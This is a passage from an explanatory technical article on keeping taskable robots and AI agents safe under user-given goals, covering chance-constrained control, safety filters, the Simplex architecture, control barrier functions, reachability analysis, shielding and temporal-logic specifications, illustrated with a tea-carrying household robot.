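# Combining user-specified goals with formal safety constraints in robots and AI agents

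## What taskable systems are and why their safety is hard to verify in advance

A taskable system is a robot or AI agent that works out its own behaviour to achieve a goal its user gives it after deployment. *Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI* (Srivastava, 2021) gives as examples household robots that set the table or do the laundry, factory robots that help workers assemble heavy components, and digital assistants that plan a vacation around the user's preferences. The manufacturer sells such a system without knowing what its owner will ask it to do. To keep it safe, engineers write a safety constraint beforehand and try to combine it with the user's goal, which arrives later in ordinary words. They write the constraint as a formal specification, a requirement in a language with exact meaning, so that a program can check it. Their methods come mainly from control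 engineering, which uses feedback to steer machines, and formal verification, which proves properties of programs.

Many older machines are safe partly because their makers restrict them. Srivastava observes that anyone may use a robot vacuum cleaner because it does one limited job and the worst likely outcome is a tug on a loose cable. An industrial robot can do more damage, so factories give it trained operators and usually keep people out of its area while it moves. A household robot that takes open-ended requests from untrained people has none of these protections. Srivastava suggests judging such systems partly by whether their makers can state conditions under which an upper bound on the expected risk holds.

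### Why verification before sale falls short

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) defines verification as determining whether a system meets its requirements. To verify a machine, engineers need the program that controls it, a model of its surroundings and the property that should hold. *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, a 2025 tutorial by Srivastava and Verma, gives the typical example of a car that must stand still once it reaches its end point and must always keep its speed between 0 and 20. The engineers list the states that would break either rule, and a tool checks whether the car's program can ever bring it into one of them.

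*Safety Beyond Verification* (Srivastava and Fainekos, 2024) argues that the designer of a taskable system cannot count on having the property to verify, the environment or the program in advance. The property depends on what the user wants, and the environment is the user's own home or workplace. The program does not exist at the time of sale, because the manufacturer ships a planning or learning algorithm that computes the machine's sensing and motor commands only after the user sets a task. This is true even if the system never learns anything after the sale, since the same algorithm computes new behaviour for every new goal.

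Designers can still prove that a robot will stay within limits on speed and acceleration for every task. Srivastava and Fainekos call such limits necessary but clearly insufficient, and give the example of a hospital robot. It can obey every speed limit and still deliver critical medication to the wrong room. Detecting that error requires knowing what the robot is carrying and for whom, which can't be determined by measuring its motion. The robot may also fail to deliver life-saving medication in an emergency. That is a safety failure too, even though a robot that never moves satisfies every physical limit.

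They think repair shops will not fill the gap either. A local garage can diagnose a vibrating brake because many cars share the same parts and faults. But a robot that has adapted to one household would need its own engineering study, and the results would transfer poorly to other robots.

Srivastava and Verma's tutorial identifies four gaps between what a user wants and what a system does. Suppose someone tells a household robot to take a mug of hot tea to the table at the end of the hallway. First, the request may leave out part of what the user means, such as that the tea should still be hot when it arrives. Second, the robot may translate the request into the wrong formal goal. Third, its planner may compute poor or surprising behaviour even for a correct goal. Fourth, the robot may not carry out the plan as computed, for example because a wheel slips on a rug. In a conventional project,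 the designer works on all four gaps before the sale, but the tutorial points out that the designer of a taskable system is not involved when the user assigns a task.

*Safety Beyond Verification* is a short position paper without experiments, and its argument is based on what information is available at what time. The argument applies more to a robot that carries medicines, where most of the danger comes from the task, than to a vacuum cleaner, where little of it does.

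### States, actions and the safety envelope

The tea errand is simple enough to write in symbols. A person is standing in the hallway, and the robot has to carry the mug past them.

The *state*, x, is a list of numbers describing the situation at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of the robot and the person, how full the mug is, and how far it tilts. The *action*, u, is what the robot chooses, such as the acceleration of its wheels. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. Because floors are uneven and people are unpredictable, this rule usually gives a probability for each possible next state. A *policy*, π, is the programmed or learned rule the system uses to choose its next action.

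The *allowed set*, A, contains the states that satisfy the safety constraint. In this example, it contains every state in which the mug is at least half a metre from the person and the tea is still in the mug.

A system in an allowed state may already be unable to avoid a forbidden one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. Engineers therefore work with the *safety envelope*, the subset of allowed states from which the system can still be kept in allowed states. Later sections describe ways of computing it, including barrier functions, which turn its boundary into a condition on each action.

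The tea robot's envelope depends on its stopping distance, which is v²/(2b) at speed v and braking rate b. If the robot moves straight towards the person at 1 metre per second, and braking harder than 0.5 metres per second squared spills the tea, it needs 1 metre to stop and has to start braking at least 1.5 metres away. At 1.2 metres nothing has gone wrong yet, but the robot has already left the envelope because it can no longer keep the mug far enough from the person without spilling the tea. With an empty tray, it could brake at 2 metres per second squared and stop within 25 centimetres, so it would be well inside the envelope at the same distance. The envelope thus depends on what the robot carries, which the user decides.

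The distinction applies to software too. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) imagine a chatbot that helps a child prepare food. Telling the child to take a bowl breaks no rule at the time, but it could lead to harm some steps later if the child takes a metal bowl and puts it in the microwave. The safe advice is to take a microwave-safe bowl.

### The constrained problem

Bajcsy and Fisac draw a line between what people value, which belongs in the objective, and what they need, which belongs in constraints that must hold at all times. The user's goal and the safety constraint fit this division. Let G be the event that the robot achieves the goal within n time steps, and let ε (epsilon) be the largest probability of a violation that anyone is prepared to accept. The problem is then:

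choose π to maximise P(G)

subject to P(xₖ is outside A for at least one k from 0 to n) ≤ ε

The system should make the user's goal as likely as possible while keeping the probability of ever leaving the allowed set A during the task to at most ε. The goal changes with each request, but A and ε can stay fixed.

The word "ever" makes the limit apply to the whole run rather than to each time step separately. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, call this a joint chance constraint. If the tea robot decides ten times a second, a one-minute trip has 600 steps, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 at each step would add up to nearly 6% per trip if the steps were independent. Under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe falls to zero over unlimited time, as the same paper notes, so a figure for ε means little without a stated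 task or period.

An optimiser will also tend to use up whatever risk ε permits. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of minimising cost under a safety requirement, and gives an example with a single decision. Doing nothing has zero cost and always ends unsafely. Making an effort has a cost of 1 and ends safely half the time. If the requirement is 25% safety, the lowest-cost policy picks each option half the time and is safe in exactly 25% of runs, although always making the effort would be safe in 50%.

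The effect also appeared in their simulated delivery robot, which had to reach its target safely with a probability of 60%. The standard policy sometimes abandoned the delivery, because a failed run used little energy, and otherwise took a long, safe route. When the researchers counted only the energy used in safe runs, the average for a successful delivery fell from 21.8 to 19.7 over 1,000 simulated runs. The tea robot can be fixed in a similar way by defining G so that a run counts as a success only if the tea arrives and the state never leaves A, which means the robot earns nothing if it brushes past the person. It may still accept a risk of up to ε where a riskier route raises its success rate.

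### Why a penalty is not a substitute

A common shortcut in machine learning is to replace the constraint with a penalty, so that the system maximises P(G) − c × P(leaving A). With c = 10, one violation counts as much as ten successful deliveries, so the system will accept a scald if the route gains enough deliveries. The formula sets no limit on the number of scalds.

*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows that c may have no correct value. In one example, the goal is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is x = π/6. The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x instead. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin x is well within the limit but cos x is at its largest.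 If c is exactly 1, the two ends tie. No value of c gives π/6, because the penalised curve bulges upward and its lowest points are at its ends.

Even when a usable coefficient exists, finding it takes work. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network that had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero, and the search took seven complete training runs. They also note a problem with accountability: lowering c relaxes a requirement just as surely as raising ε from 0.001 to 0.01, but the change is less visible because it looks like routine tuning.

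The mathematical objection is weaker for the problem in this section. Schmid and Fochesato's group proved that, if the system may choose at random between policies before it starts, a correct coefficient exists under their technical assumptions. The coefficient still has to be derived from the constraint, so their algorithm raises or lowers it until the resulting policy just meets the required probability. The best policy can be a random mixture of two, so the tea robot might in effect choose at random between a cautious and a bolder way past the person. The mixture meets the limit on average, but a person who encounters the bolder policy may face more risk than the limit allows.

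Ramirez and colleagues consider a penalty, rather than a constraint, appropriate for a soft preference such as a smoother ride. They also concede that a constraint that holds on the training data can fail on new data.

### Proofs and estimates

Engineers call a controller "formally verified" when someone has written a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings, stated a property, and proved that every behaviour possible in the model has that property. As Mitsch and Platzer explain in *ModelPlex*, the verified properties hold for the real system if it fits the model, but otherwise the proof gives no guarantee.

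A proof that the tea robot always stops in time would assume that its brakes deliver 0.5 metres per second squared, that its sensors measure the distance correctly and that the person stands still. If the person steps forward, the proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to the hallway. One remedy that Hobbs and colleagues describe is to include the uncertainty in the model, for instance by letting the person move in any direction up to a certain speed. This makes the robot more cautious. If the person can walk faster than the robot can reverse, they can always come within half a metre of the mug, and the envelope is empty. Engineers have to assume something about people, and Bajcsy and Fisac note that the traditional worst-case assumptions often make machines overly cautious in ordinary encounters.

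Better proof tools do not remove this dependence. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) used three theorem provers to carry a proof from the model of a robot down to the program it executes. The proof still depended on the physical environment behaving as the model assumes, so monitors checked this while the robot ran.

The sceptic Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes the same point with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their result did not cover the physical landing, or even hardware faults such as a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so no such proof could cover the remaining 80%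 or so.

Engineers can estimate the risk of a violation from repeated trials. A robot with violation probability p completes n independent runs without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p of roughly 3/n, so after 300 clean runs an engineer can put the risk below about 1% per run with 95% confidence. This method needs no model of how the robot works, but it assumes that future runs resemble the tested ones, and a new task may break that assumption. It is also slow when the acceptable risk is very low. Hobbs and colleagues report that civil aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" at a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating that rate would take about three billion hours without a failure. A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, but only cases that its model includes.

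Many results in this field combine proof with measurement. An engineer may prove that the probability of a violation is at most ε in a model whose probabilities come from measurement, so the result is no more reliable than those measurements.

Researchers have taken three main approaches. One enforces a fixed safety envelope at runtime, whatever the task. Another builds a controller for each task, along with a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that the controller meets the specification. The third leaves the system as it is and assesses its capabilities, for example by querying it in a simulator, so that the user knows which tasks to give it. Sceptics reply that formal guarantees only shift the difficulty to building an accurate model. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calls the biological modelling that some proposals for AI in general would need "wildly past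 the state of the art". A hallway with one robot and one person is far easier to model than a human body, but engineers still model the person less accurately than anything else in the hallway.

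## One safety envelope enforced under every task

The tea robot has to keep its mug half a metre from people, and the same rule makes sense when it carries laundry or a stack of plates. If designers can write a constraint once for all tasks, a separate component can enforce it alongside the policy. This *safety filter* checks each action the policy proposes and changes any that would take the robot out of the safety envelope. The user can then set any goal, and the policy can be an unverified neural network.

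Some fighter jets already have such a filter, which overrides a human pilot instead of a policy. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

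A filter makes it unnecessary to verify the controller it supervises, which can even be a human pilot, whom nobody can verify. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two sorting programs, one slow but simple enough to verify and the other fast but too complex to verify. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, whatever does the fast sorting, and Sha points out that it could even be a person.

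The same independence is valuable in a robot. Hobbs and colleagues note that the safety proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat the proof when they update that controller. This resolves much of the difficulty with taskable systems, because the manufacturer can verify the filter by the time of sale, even though the program that will carry out the user's task does not exist yet.

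In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) similarly propose putting as little trust as possible in the learned parts of a system and surrounding them with simpler "guards", some of which engineers can verify by conventional means. Their reasoning starts from the limits of testing. Aircraft makers do not have to test for billions of hours because they understand their software well enough to argue that it contains few or no faults, and a feasible amount of testing then supports that argument. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning.

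The quality of the policy still matters. Hobbs and colleagues see the filter as an added safeguard for a main controller that is already trusted to some degree, and a policy that constantly triggers the filter will make little progress on its task.

### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* is a filter that switches between two controllers. The main controller does the task and is untrusted. The fallback controller is simpler and serves only to keep the machine safe, for example by stopping it. A monitor tracks the state and the proposed actions, and a switching rule determines which controller is in charge. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes.

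Sha finds the same idea in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region that the secondary controller can handle.

Hobbs and colleagues give the switching rule as a short algorithm. At each time step, the monitor uses the dynamics to predict the state that the proposed action would produce. If that state is inside the envelope, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback controller acts.

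Suppose the tea robot is approaching the person at 1 metre per second. Its stopping distance is 1 metre, so its envelope begins 1.5 metres from the person. The monitor runs ten times a second. At 1.65 metres, the policy proposes to keep going. That would bring the robot to 1.55 metres, so the monitor allows it. At the next check, the same proposal would bring the robot to 1.45 metres, so the monitor rejects it. The fallback controller brakes from 1.55 metres, and the robot stops 0.55 metres from the person.

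The safety proof is an induction over time steps and assumes nothing about the policy. The robot starts inside the envelope. At each step, it either takes an action that the monitor has found will keep it inside, or it uses the fallback controller, which by construction keeps it inside from any state in the envelope. The robot therefore never leaves the envelope.

A designer who can't write down the envelope in advance can have the monitor simulate the fallback controller instead. For each proposed action, the monitor predicts the next state and simulates the fallback from there. It accepts the action only if the simulated path stays in the allowed set and ends somewhere known to be safe. A ground robot's path can end with the robot standing still, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its path may end in a circle it can fly repeatedly.

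*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses runtime checks so that engineers don't have to verify the fallback controller beforehand. In one way this can work, described by Hobbs and colleagues, the fallback only proposes escape plans and the monitor checks each one. If a new plan fails, the machine follows the last plan that passed. Mehmood and colleagues applied their version to groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks and proved that the aircraft would not collide, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

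The designer must also decide when to return control to the main controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module does this once the system is safe and stable. If control returns too soon, the machine can switch rapidly between the two controllers at the edge of the envelope, which wears out motors and is unpleasant for passengers. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

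Intervening too early is also a problem. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided that Auto GCAS should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

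### Barrier functions

A barrier function replaces the sudden switch with a limit that tightens as the machine nears the edge of its envelope. It assigns each state x a number h(x) that is positive inside the envelope, zero on its boundary and negative outside, so the machine stays in the envelope as long as h(x) ≥ 0.

In the 1940s, Nagumo proved that, under regularity conditions, a system stays in such a set exactly when h is not decreasing at any point of the boundary. His condition says nothing about states just inside, so a filter based on it alone could wait until the last instant. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the version now in use, which extends the condition to the whole envelope:

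dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α (alpha) is positive and has the unit "per second". The fastest rate at which h may fall is proportional to h, so at h = 0 it must not fall at all. A function h is a *control barrier function* if, in every state, the machine has at least one action that meets this condition. The general definition replaces αh with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero.

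The condition keeps the state inside the envelope because of a short calculation. Multiply h by e^(αt), where t is time. The rate of change of the product is e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), and the condition makes this zero or positive. The product therefore never decreases, which gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt)

If h starts at zero or above, the right-hand side never becomes negative, so neither does h. If a disturbance has pushed the state outside the set, h(0) is negative, and the same inequality forces h back towards zero. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) also covers an earlier kind of barrier function that is defined only inside the set. Ames and colleagues usually prefer the newer kind because it is also defined outside the set.

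They also cite a converse result. If any controller can keep the system inside a bounded envelope that includes its boundary, then h meets the general definition, given a smoothness condition. Barrier functions can therefore enforce any envelope of this kind that another method can.

### The filter in the hallway

Let h be the gap between the mug and the person minus the minimum distance of 0.5 metres. If the robot approaches at speed u and the person stands still, h falls at the rate u. The condition becomes −u ≥ −αh, or

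u ≤ αh

With the mug 1 metre from the person, h is 0.5 metres. If α is 1 per second and the policy requests 1 metre per second, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5 metres per second. If the sensor may overstate the gap by 0.1 metres, the true h could be as low as 0.4 metres, so the filter has to use that value and allow only 0.4 metres per second.

With an empty tray, the robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it can stop within 0.5 metres from speeds up to √(2 × 2 × 0.5), or about 1.41 metres per second. The filter allows about a third of that speed because of the designer's choice of α. With α = 2, the filter would let the requested 1 metre per second through unchanged.

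A larger α allows a faster approach but requires harder braking later, so the designer can't raise α until the filter permits 1.41 metres per second. A robot that follows the limit u = αh slows down at the rate αu. To allow 1.41 metres per second at this distance, α would have to be 2.83, and staying on the limit would then require braking at 4 metres per second squared, twice the robot's maximum. With α = 2 and a speed of 1 metre per second, the required braking is 2 metres per second squared, which equals that maximum. When the robot carries tea, α = 1 and a speed of 0.5 metres per second require braking at 0.5 metres per second squared, the maximum allowed with tea on board.

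In a hallway the robot can also move sideways, so the filter has to choose among many permitted velocities. It does this by solving a small optimisation problem at every time step:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u_req‖²

subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here u_req is the action the policy requested, and the double bars measure the distance between the two actions. This is a *quadratic program* because it minimises a squared distance under constraints that are linear in u. The constraints are linear as long as the dynamics depend linearly on the action, which Ames and colleagues assume. With a single constraint and no limits on the action, the solution can be written as a formula. Computers can solve larger quadratic programs fast enough for control.

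Suppose the policy outputs a velocity of 1 metre per second at 45 degrees to the line between the robot and the person. That velocity has components of 0.71 metres per second towards the person and 0.71 sideways. The filter reduces the component towards the person to 0.5 and leaves the sideways component unchanged, so the robot curves away from the person and loses little speed.

The example so far treats speed as something the robot can set instantly. Real motors set acceleration, which does not appear in the rate of change of h. It appears only in the rate of change of that rate. Ames and colleagues handle this by applying the barrier condition twice. The first application gives the quantity αh − v, where v is now the current speed and which must also stay non-negative. The second requires this quantity to fall no faster than in proportion to itself. With both constants equal to 1 per second,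 the limit on the acceleration a is

a ≤ h − 2v

At h = 0.5 metres and a speed of 0.2 metres per second, the robot may still accelerate at 0.1 metres per second squared. At 0.5 metres per second, it has to brake at 0.5 metres per second squared. At 1 metre per second, αh − v is already negative and the formula requires braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, which would spill the tea. The filter therefore has to start acting further away, while h and αh − v are both still positive.

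### Computing the largest envelope

The simple gap function worked in the hallway because one number described the danger. In general, someone has to find the envelope before a filter can enforce it. *Reachability analysis* computes the largest possible envelope by working backwards from the forbidden states. The computer first marks every state that breaks the constraint. It then marks every state from which all available actions lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the envelope.

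For the tea robot, the first round marks every state in which the mug is less than 0.5 metres away. The next round might mark a state in which the mug is 0.52 metres away and the gap is closing at 1 metre per second, because even with the hardest permitted braking, the gap would be less than 0.5 metres a tenth of a second later. When the process ends, the unmarked states are those in which the gap is at least 0.5 metres plus the stopping distance, which is the same envelope as before.

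If the person can move too, the calculation becomes a game between the robot and the person. A state is safe only if the robot can counter the worst movement the person could make. In continuous time, the solution of a Hamilton-Jacobi equation determines which states are safe. Computers usually solve this differential equation on a grid of states.

The method requires a lot of computation because it uses a grid. With 100 values for each variable, every additional variable multiplies the work by 100. Distance and speed give 10,000 grid points. Hobbs and colleagues describe two aircraft in formation at the same altitude with eight variables, the two-dimensional position and velocity of each. The same resolution would need 10^16 points. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 variables, one angle and one speed for each joint, and would need 10^28 points.

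Engineers can avoid the grid if they accept an envelope that may be much smaller than the largest one. If the dynamics are polynomials, software can search for a polynomial barrier function and prove the necessary inequalities by writing expressions as sums of squares. Ames and colleagues point to lane-keeping and cruise-control functions found this way. The search takes a moderate to high amount of computation, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

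They can also do part of the computation while the machine runs. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* describes a car whose computer calculates the set of states the car may reach over a short period. The car switches to its safety controller if this set touches an obstacle or the set that an opposing vehicle may reach. Looking only at states near the current one takes far less computation than covering them all. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the look-ahead gets longer.

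*Learned barrier functions* avoid the grid by training a neural network to output h. The training penalises the network when it gives a positive value to a forbidden state, or when no action meets the barrier condition at a state it labels as safe. Training needs only sampled states, so the method can handle machines with too many variables for a grid.

Training does not prove that the network is correct, because it checks the condition only at the samples. If an engineer tests a million random states and finds no error, the network is wrong on fewer than about three in a million states, with 95% confidence. However, the robot does not visit states at random. If the network wrongly treats a shortcut as safe, an efficient policy may take it on every trip. An engineer can close the gaps between samples by proving a limit on how fast the network's output changes, but sampling the whole space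 closely enough brings back the grid and the computation it requires.

Learning is safer in the fallback controller than in the barrier function. Hobbs and colleagues mention a filter whose fallback is a neural network that approximates an optimal controller. If a monitor checks each escape plan by simulating it, a bad network makes the robot more cautious but doesn't invalidate the safety proof. A learned barrier function is itself the check, so an error in it can let an unsafe action through.

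### Shielding

When a system has a finite number of states and actions, the same backward calculation produces a *shield*, a table of the actions the system is allowed to take in each state. Researchers use shields mainly in reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes shields as blocking particular actions and lists them among the supervisory layers that roboticists place outside the policy.

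For example, suppose a robot must never run out of power away from its charger. Each time step uses one unit of charge, whether the robot moves or waits, and the robot can move one cell per step. The forbidden states are those in which the robot has no charge and is at least one cell from the charger. With one unit left at a distance of two or more, every action leads to a forbidden state, so the first round marks these states as unsafe. The second round marks the states with two units left at a distance of three or more. When the process ends, the safe states are those in which the number of units left is at least the distance in cells.

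When the robot is three cells from the charger with four units of charge left, it may wait or move towards the charger. The shield blocks it from moving away, because that would leave three units for four cells. With three units left at the same distance, the robot may only move towards the charger. The same shield works for any errand because its table depends only on charge and distance.

A shield can also enforce rules about the order of events. Designers write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never A" or "never A before B". For the rule "never open the oven before switching it off", the computer adds to each state a record of whether the oven has been switched off. This doubles the number of states, but the backward calculation is otherwise the same.

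A shield can act during training as well as afterwards, so the robot does not have to run its battery flat repeatedly to learn to avoid it. The shield needs a list of the possible next states for each action, but no probabilities or rewards. If the list omits something that can happen, such as a worn battery losing two units in one step, the shield's guarantee no longer applies. In a continuous world, the designer must first divide the states into cells. Srinivasan and Coogan (2019) note in *Control of Mobile Robots Using Barrier Functions Under Temporal Logic Specifications* that this division takes a lot of computation for complex dynamics. Their method avoids it by translating temporal logic rules into a sequence of barrier functions.

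### What the proof assumes

A barrier function guarantees that h never becomes negative only if five assumptions hold. Simplex and shielding need their own versions of the same five.

1. The dynamics in the model match the machine. Suppose the robot with the empty tray uses its full braking limit and approaches at 1.41 metres per second when h is 0.5 metres. If a wet floor halves its braking to 1 metre per second squared, it needs 1 metre to stop. It uses up the half metre of h and then the half metre of minimum distance, and comes to rest just as it touches the person.

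2. Disturbances stay within a known bound. If the person may step forward at up to 0.3 metres per second, the condition becomes u ≤ αh − 0.3, and the permitted speed in the example drops from 0.5 to 0.2. Small errors in the bound do limited damage. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays in a slightly enlarged set. In the hallway with α = 1, an unmodelled drift of 0.05 metres per second can take the mug at most 5 centimetres past the limit. For random disturbances that rule out certainty, Singletary, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty*, put the condition on a measure of risk instead.

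3. The filter has the true state, or a measurement with a known maximum error. The allowance of 0.1 metres in the example covers a sensor that misjudges the distance, but not one that misses the person altogether. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this the main difficulty for guards. A conventional navigation system can tell a drone whether it is inside its permitted airspace. A self-driving car generally needs machine learning to find pedestrians, and its guard may have to rely on the same kind of component that it was supposed to make harmless.

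4. At every step, at least one action meets all the constraints. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the condition in the example gives u ≤ −0.5, so the robot has to back away at 0.5 metres per second. With a wall behind it, it can't. The basic quadratic program in Ames and colleagues' paper assumes unlimited actions, and a real motor can make it unsolvable. Several constraints can also conflict even when each is reasonable alone. Srinivasan and Coogan keep their program solvable by relaxing some safety constraints in order of priority, which means that the robot always has an action but may violate the less important constraints.

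5. The filter samples the state often enough. Between two checks, the robot holds the last permitted speed. With α = 1 and a check every 0.1 seconds, h falls by at most a tenth per step. If the checks were 1.5 seconds apart, a robot at h = 0.5 would travel 0.75 metres before the next one and end up 25 centimetres past the limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common remedy, which is to shrink the envelope by a margin based on the fastest possible change of state and the length of a time step. For a robot that moves at no more than 1 metre per second and checks ten times a second, the margin is 10 centimetres.

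The software also has to run as designed. Sha lists three properties to verify: faults in the untrusted part must not corrupt the trusted part, the trusted part must run on time, and it must work correctly despite the faults the designers planned for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle. If an operating system crash stops either one, the system loses this protection, even if all five assumptions hold.

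A single envelope for every task can also make the robot more cautious than necessary. If the filter has no information about what the robot is carrying, the designer has to assume the most delicate load, so a robot with an empty tray brakes as gently as one with a full mug. Adding the load to the state removes this extra caution but requires one more variable and a sensor that can distinguish a full mug from an empty tray. Even then, the filter covers only the dangers that its designers put into h, so the hospital robot that takes medication to the wrong room would pass every check.

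The guarantee also doesn't cover reaching the goal. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes how the filtered system can settle at an unwanted resting point. Suppose the person stands in the middle of the hallway and the policy keeps requesting motion straight ahead. With α = 1, h shrinks from 0.5 metres to about 2.5 centimetres in three seconds, and the robot slows in proportion. At each moment the filter picks the permitted action closest to the request, and when the request points straight at the person, that action contains no sideways movement. The robot comes practically to a standstill half a metre from the person, where it satisfies the constraint indefinitely without delivering the tea.

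## A certified controller built for each task

A safety filter is working as designed when it leaves the tea robot standing in front of a person, because the safety envelope doesn't include the robot's goal of reaching the table at the end of the hallway. Some engineers therefore write the goal and the safety constraint into one formal specification and have a computer derive a controller that provably meets both.

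The case for doing this is strong. A filter changes only the next action, so it may let the policy drive the robot into a passage where every way forward is forbidden. A controller computed for the whole task can take another route from the start. If the computation finds no safe route, the user can learn this before the robot moves. The guarantee also covers reaching the goal, which is a safety matter for the hospital robot.

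The simplest specification of this kind is *reach-avoid*. From every permitted starting state, the system must enter a goal set within T steps and stay in the allowed set until it gets there. The requirement ends on arrival, so a robot that reached the table at full speed and then hit the wall behind it would still satisfy the specification. Designers can prevent this by restricting the goal set to states with low speed.

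### Writing the task as a formula

More complicated tasks need temporal logic, which has two common versions. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes order, with the symbols □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". Signal temporal logic (STL) adds deadlines and measured quantities. Lindemann, Pappas and Dimarogonas (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Nonholonomic Systems under Risk Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, call the properties that LTL can express qualitative and those of STL quantitative. A robot that delivers the tea next week satisfies "eventually deliver" in LTL. In STL, the tea errand becomes three formulas:

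□ (d ≥ 0.5)

◇[0,60] (e ≤ 0.1)

□ (full → θ ≤ 10)

Here d is the distance in metres between the mug and the person, e is the distance between the mug and its place on the table, and θ is the tilt of the mug in degrees. The interval [0,60] sets a deadline of 60 seconds. The arrow means "if, then", so the robot may tilt an empty mug to any angle. Only the delivery formula depends on the user, and turning spoken words into such a formula is a separate problem.

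STL also gives each run a number, its *robustness*, which is zero or positive when the run satisfies the formula. For "always", the robustness is the smallest margin over the run. For "eventually", it is the largest, and for several formulas joined by "and", it is the smallest of their values. If the mug's closest approach to the person is 0.55 metres, the distance rule has a robustness of 0.05. If the mug ends up 4 centimetres from its place, the delivery formula has a robustness of 0.06, and the two formulas joined by "and" have a robustness of 0.05. Tilt is in degrees, so the designer has to rescale it before comparing it with metres.

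A camera may give only a probability distribution for the person's position. Lindemann and colleagues extend STL to such cases by limiting a measure of risk, such as the average outcome in the worst 20% of cases. In one of their examples, two paths run near obstacles whose positions are uncertain, and only one path reaches the centre of the target. When they doubled the variance of the obstacles' positions, that path still ranked higher on a test based on a 50% probability, but the other path now ranked higher on the measure based on the worst cases.

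Their logic can limit the risk of hitting the obstacle at each moment but not over the whole run, so the risk can still add up over the 600-step trip. The authors chose this weaker form because it is easier to compute.

### From a formula to a sequence of barrier programs

Srinivasan and Coogan translate LTL formulas into barrier functions without dividing the state space into cells. Their method accepts formulas built from four kinds of requirement: something always holds, eventually happens, happens again and again, or eventually becomes true and stays true. Each basic condition, such as "the mug is at the table", needs a smooth function that is positive where the condition holds.

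Their method allows only conditions joined by "and" within each requirement, so the rule about the full mug does not fit directly. A designer could replace it with a single smooth limit on tilt that falls from, say, 90 degrees for an empty mug to 10 degrees for a full one.

The translation produces a list of reach-avoid steps. For "fetch the tea from the kitchen, then take it to the table", the first step is to reach the kitchen and the second is to reach the table, both while staying in the safe set. A task that never ends, such as a patrol, becomes a finite list followed by a second list that repeats forever.

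For each step, the robot solves a quadratic program at every moment. The safe set contributes the barrier condition described earlier. The target needs a stronger condition, because under the ordinary one a robot starting outside the set may only approach it ever more slowly. With h now negative outside the target and positive inside, one version of the stronger condition is

dh/dt ≥ γ√|h|

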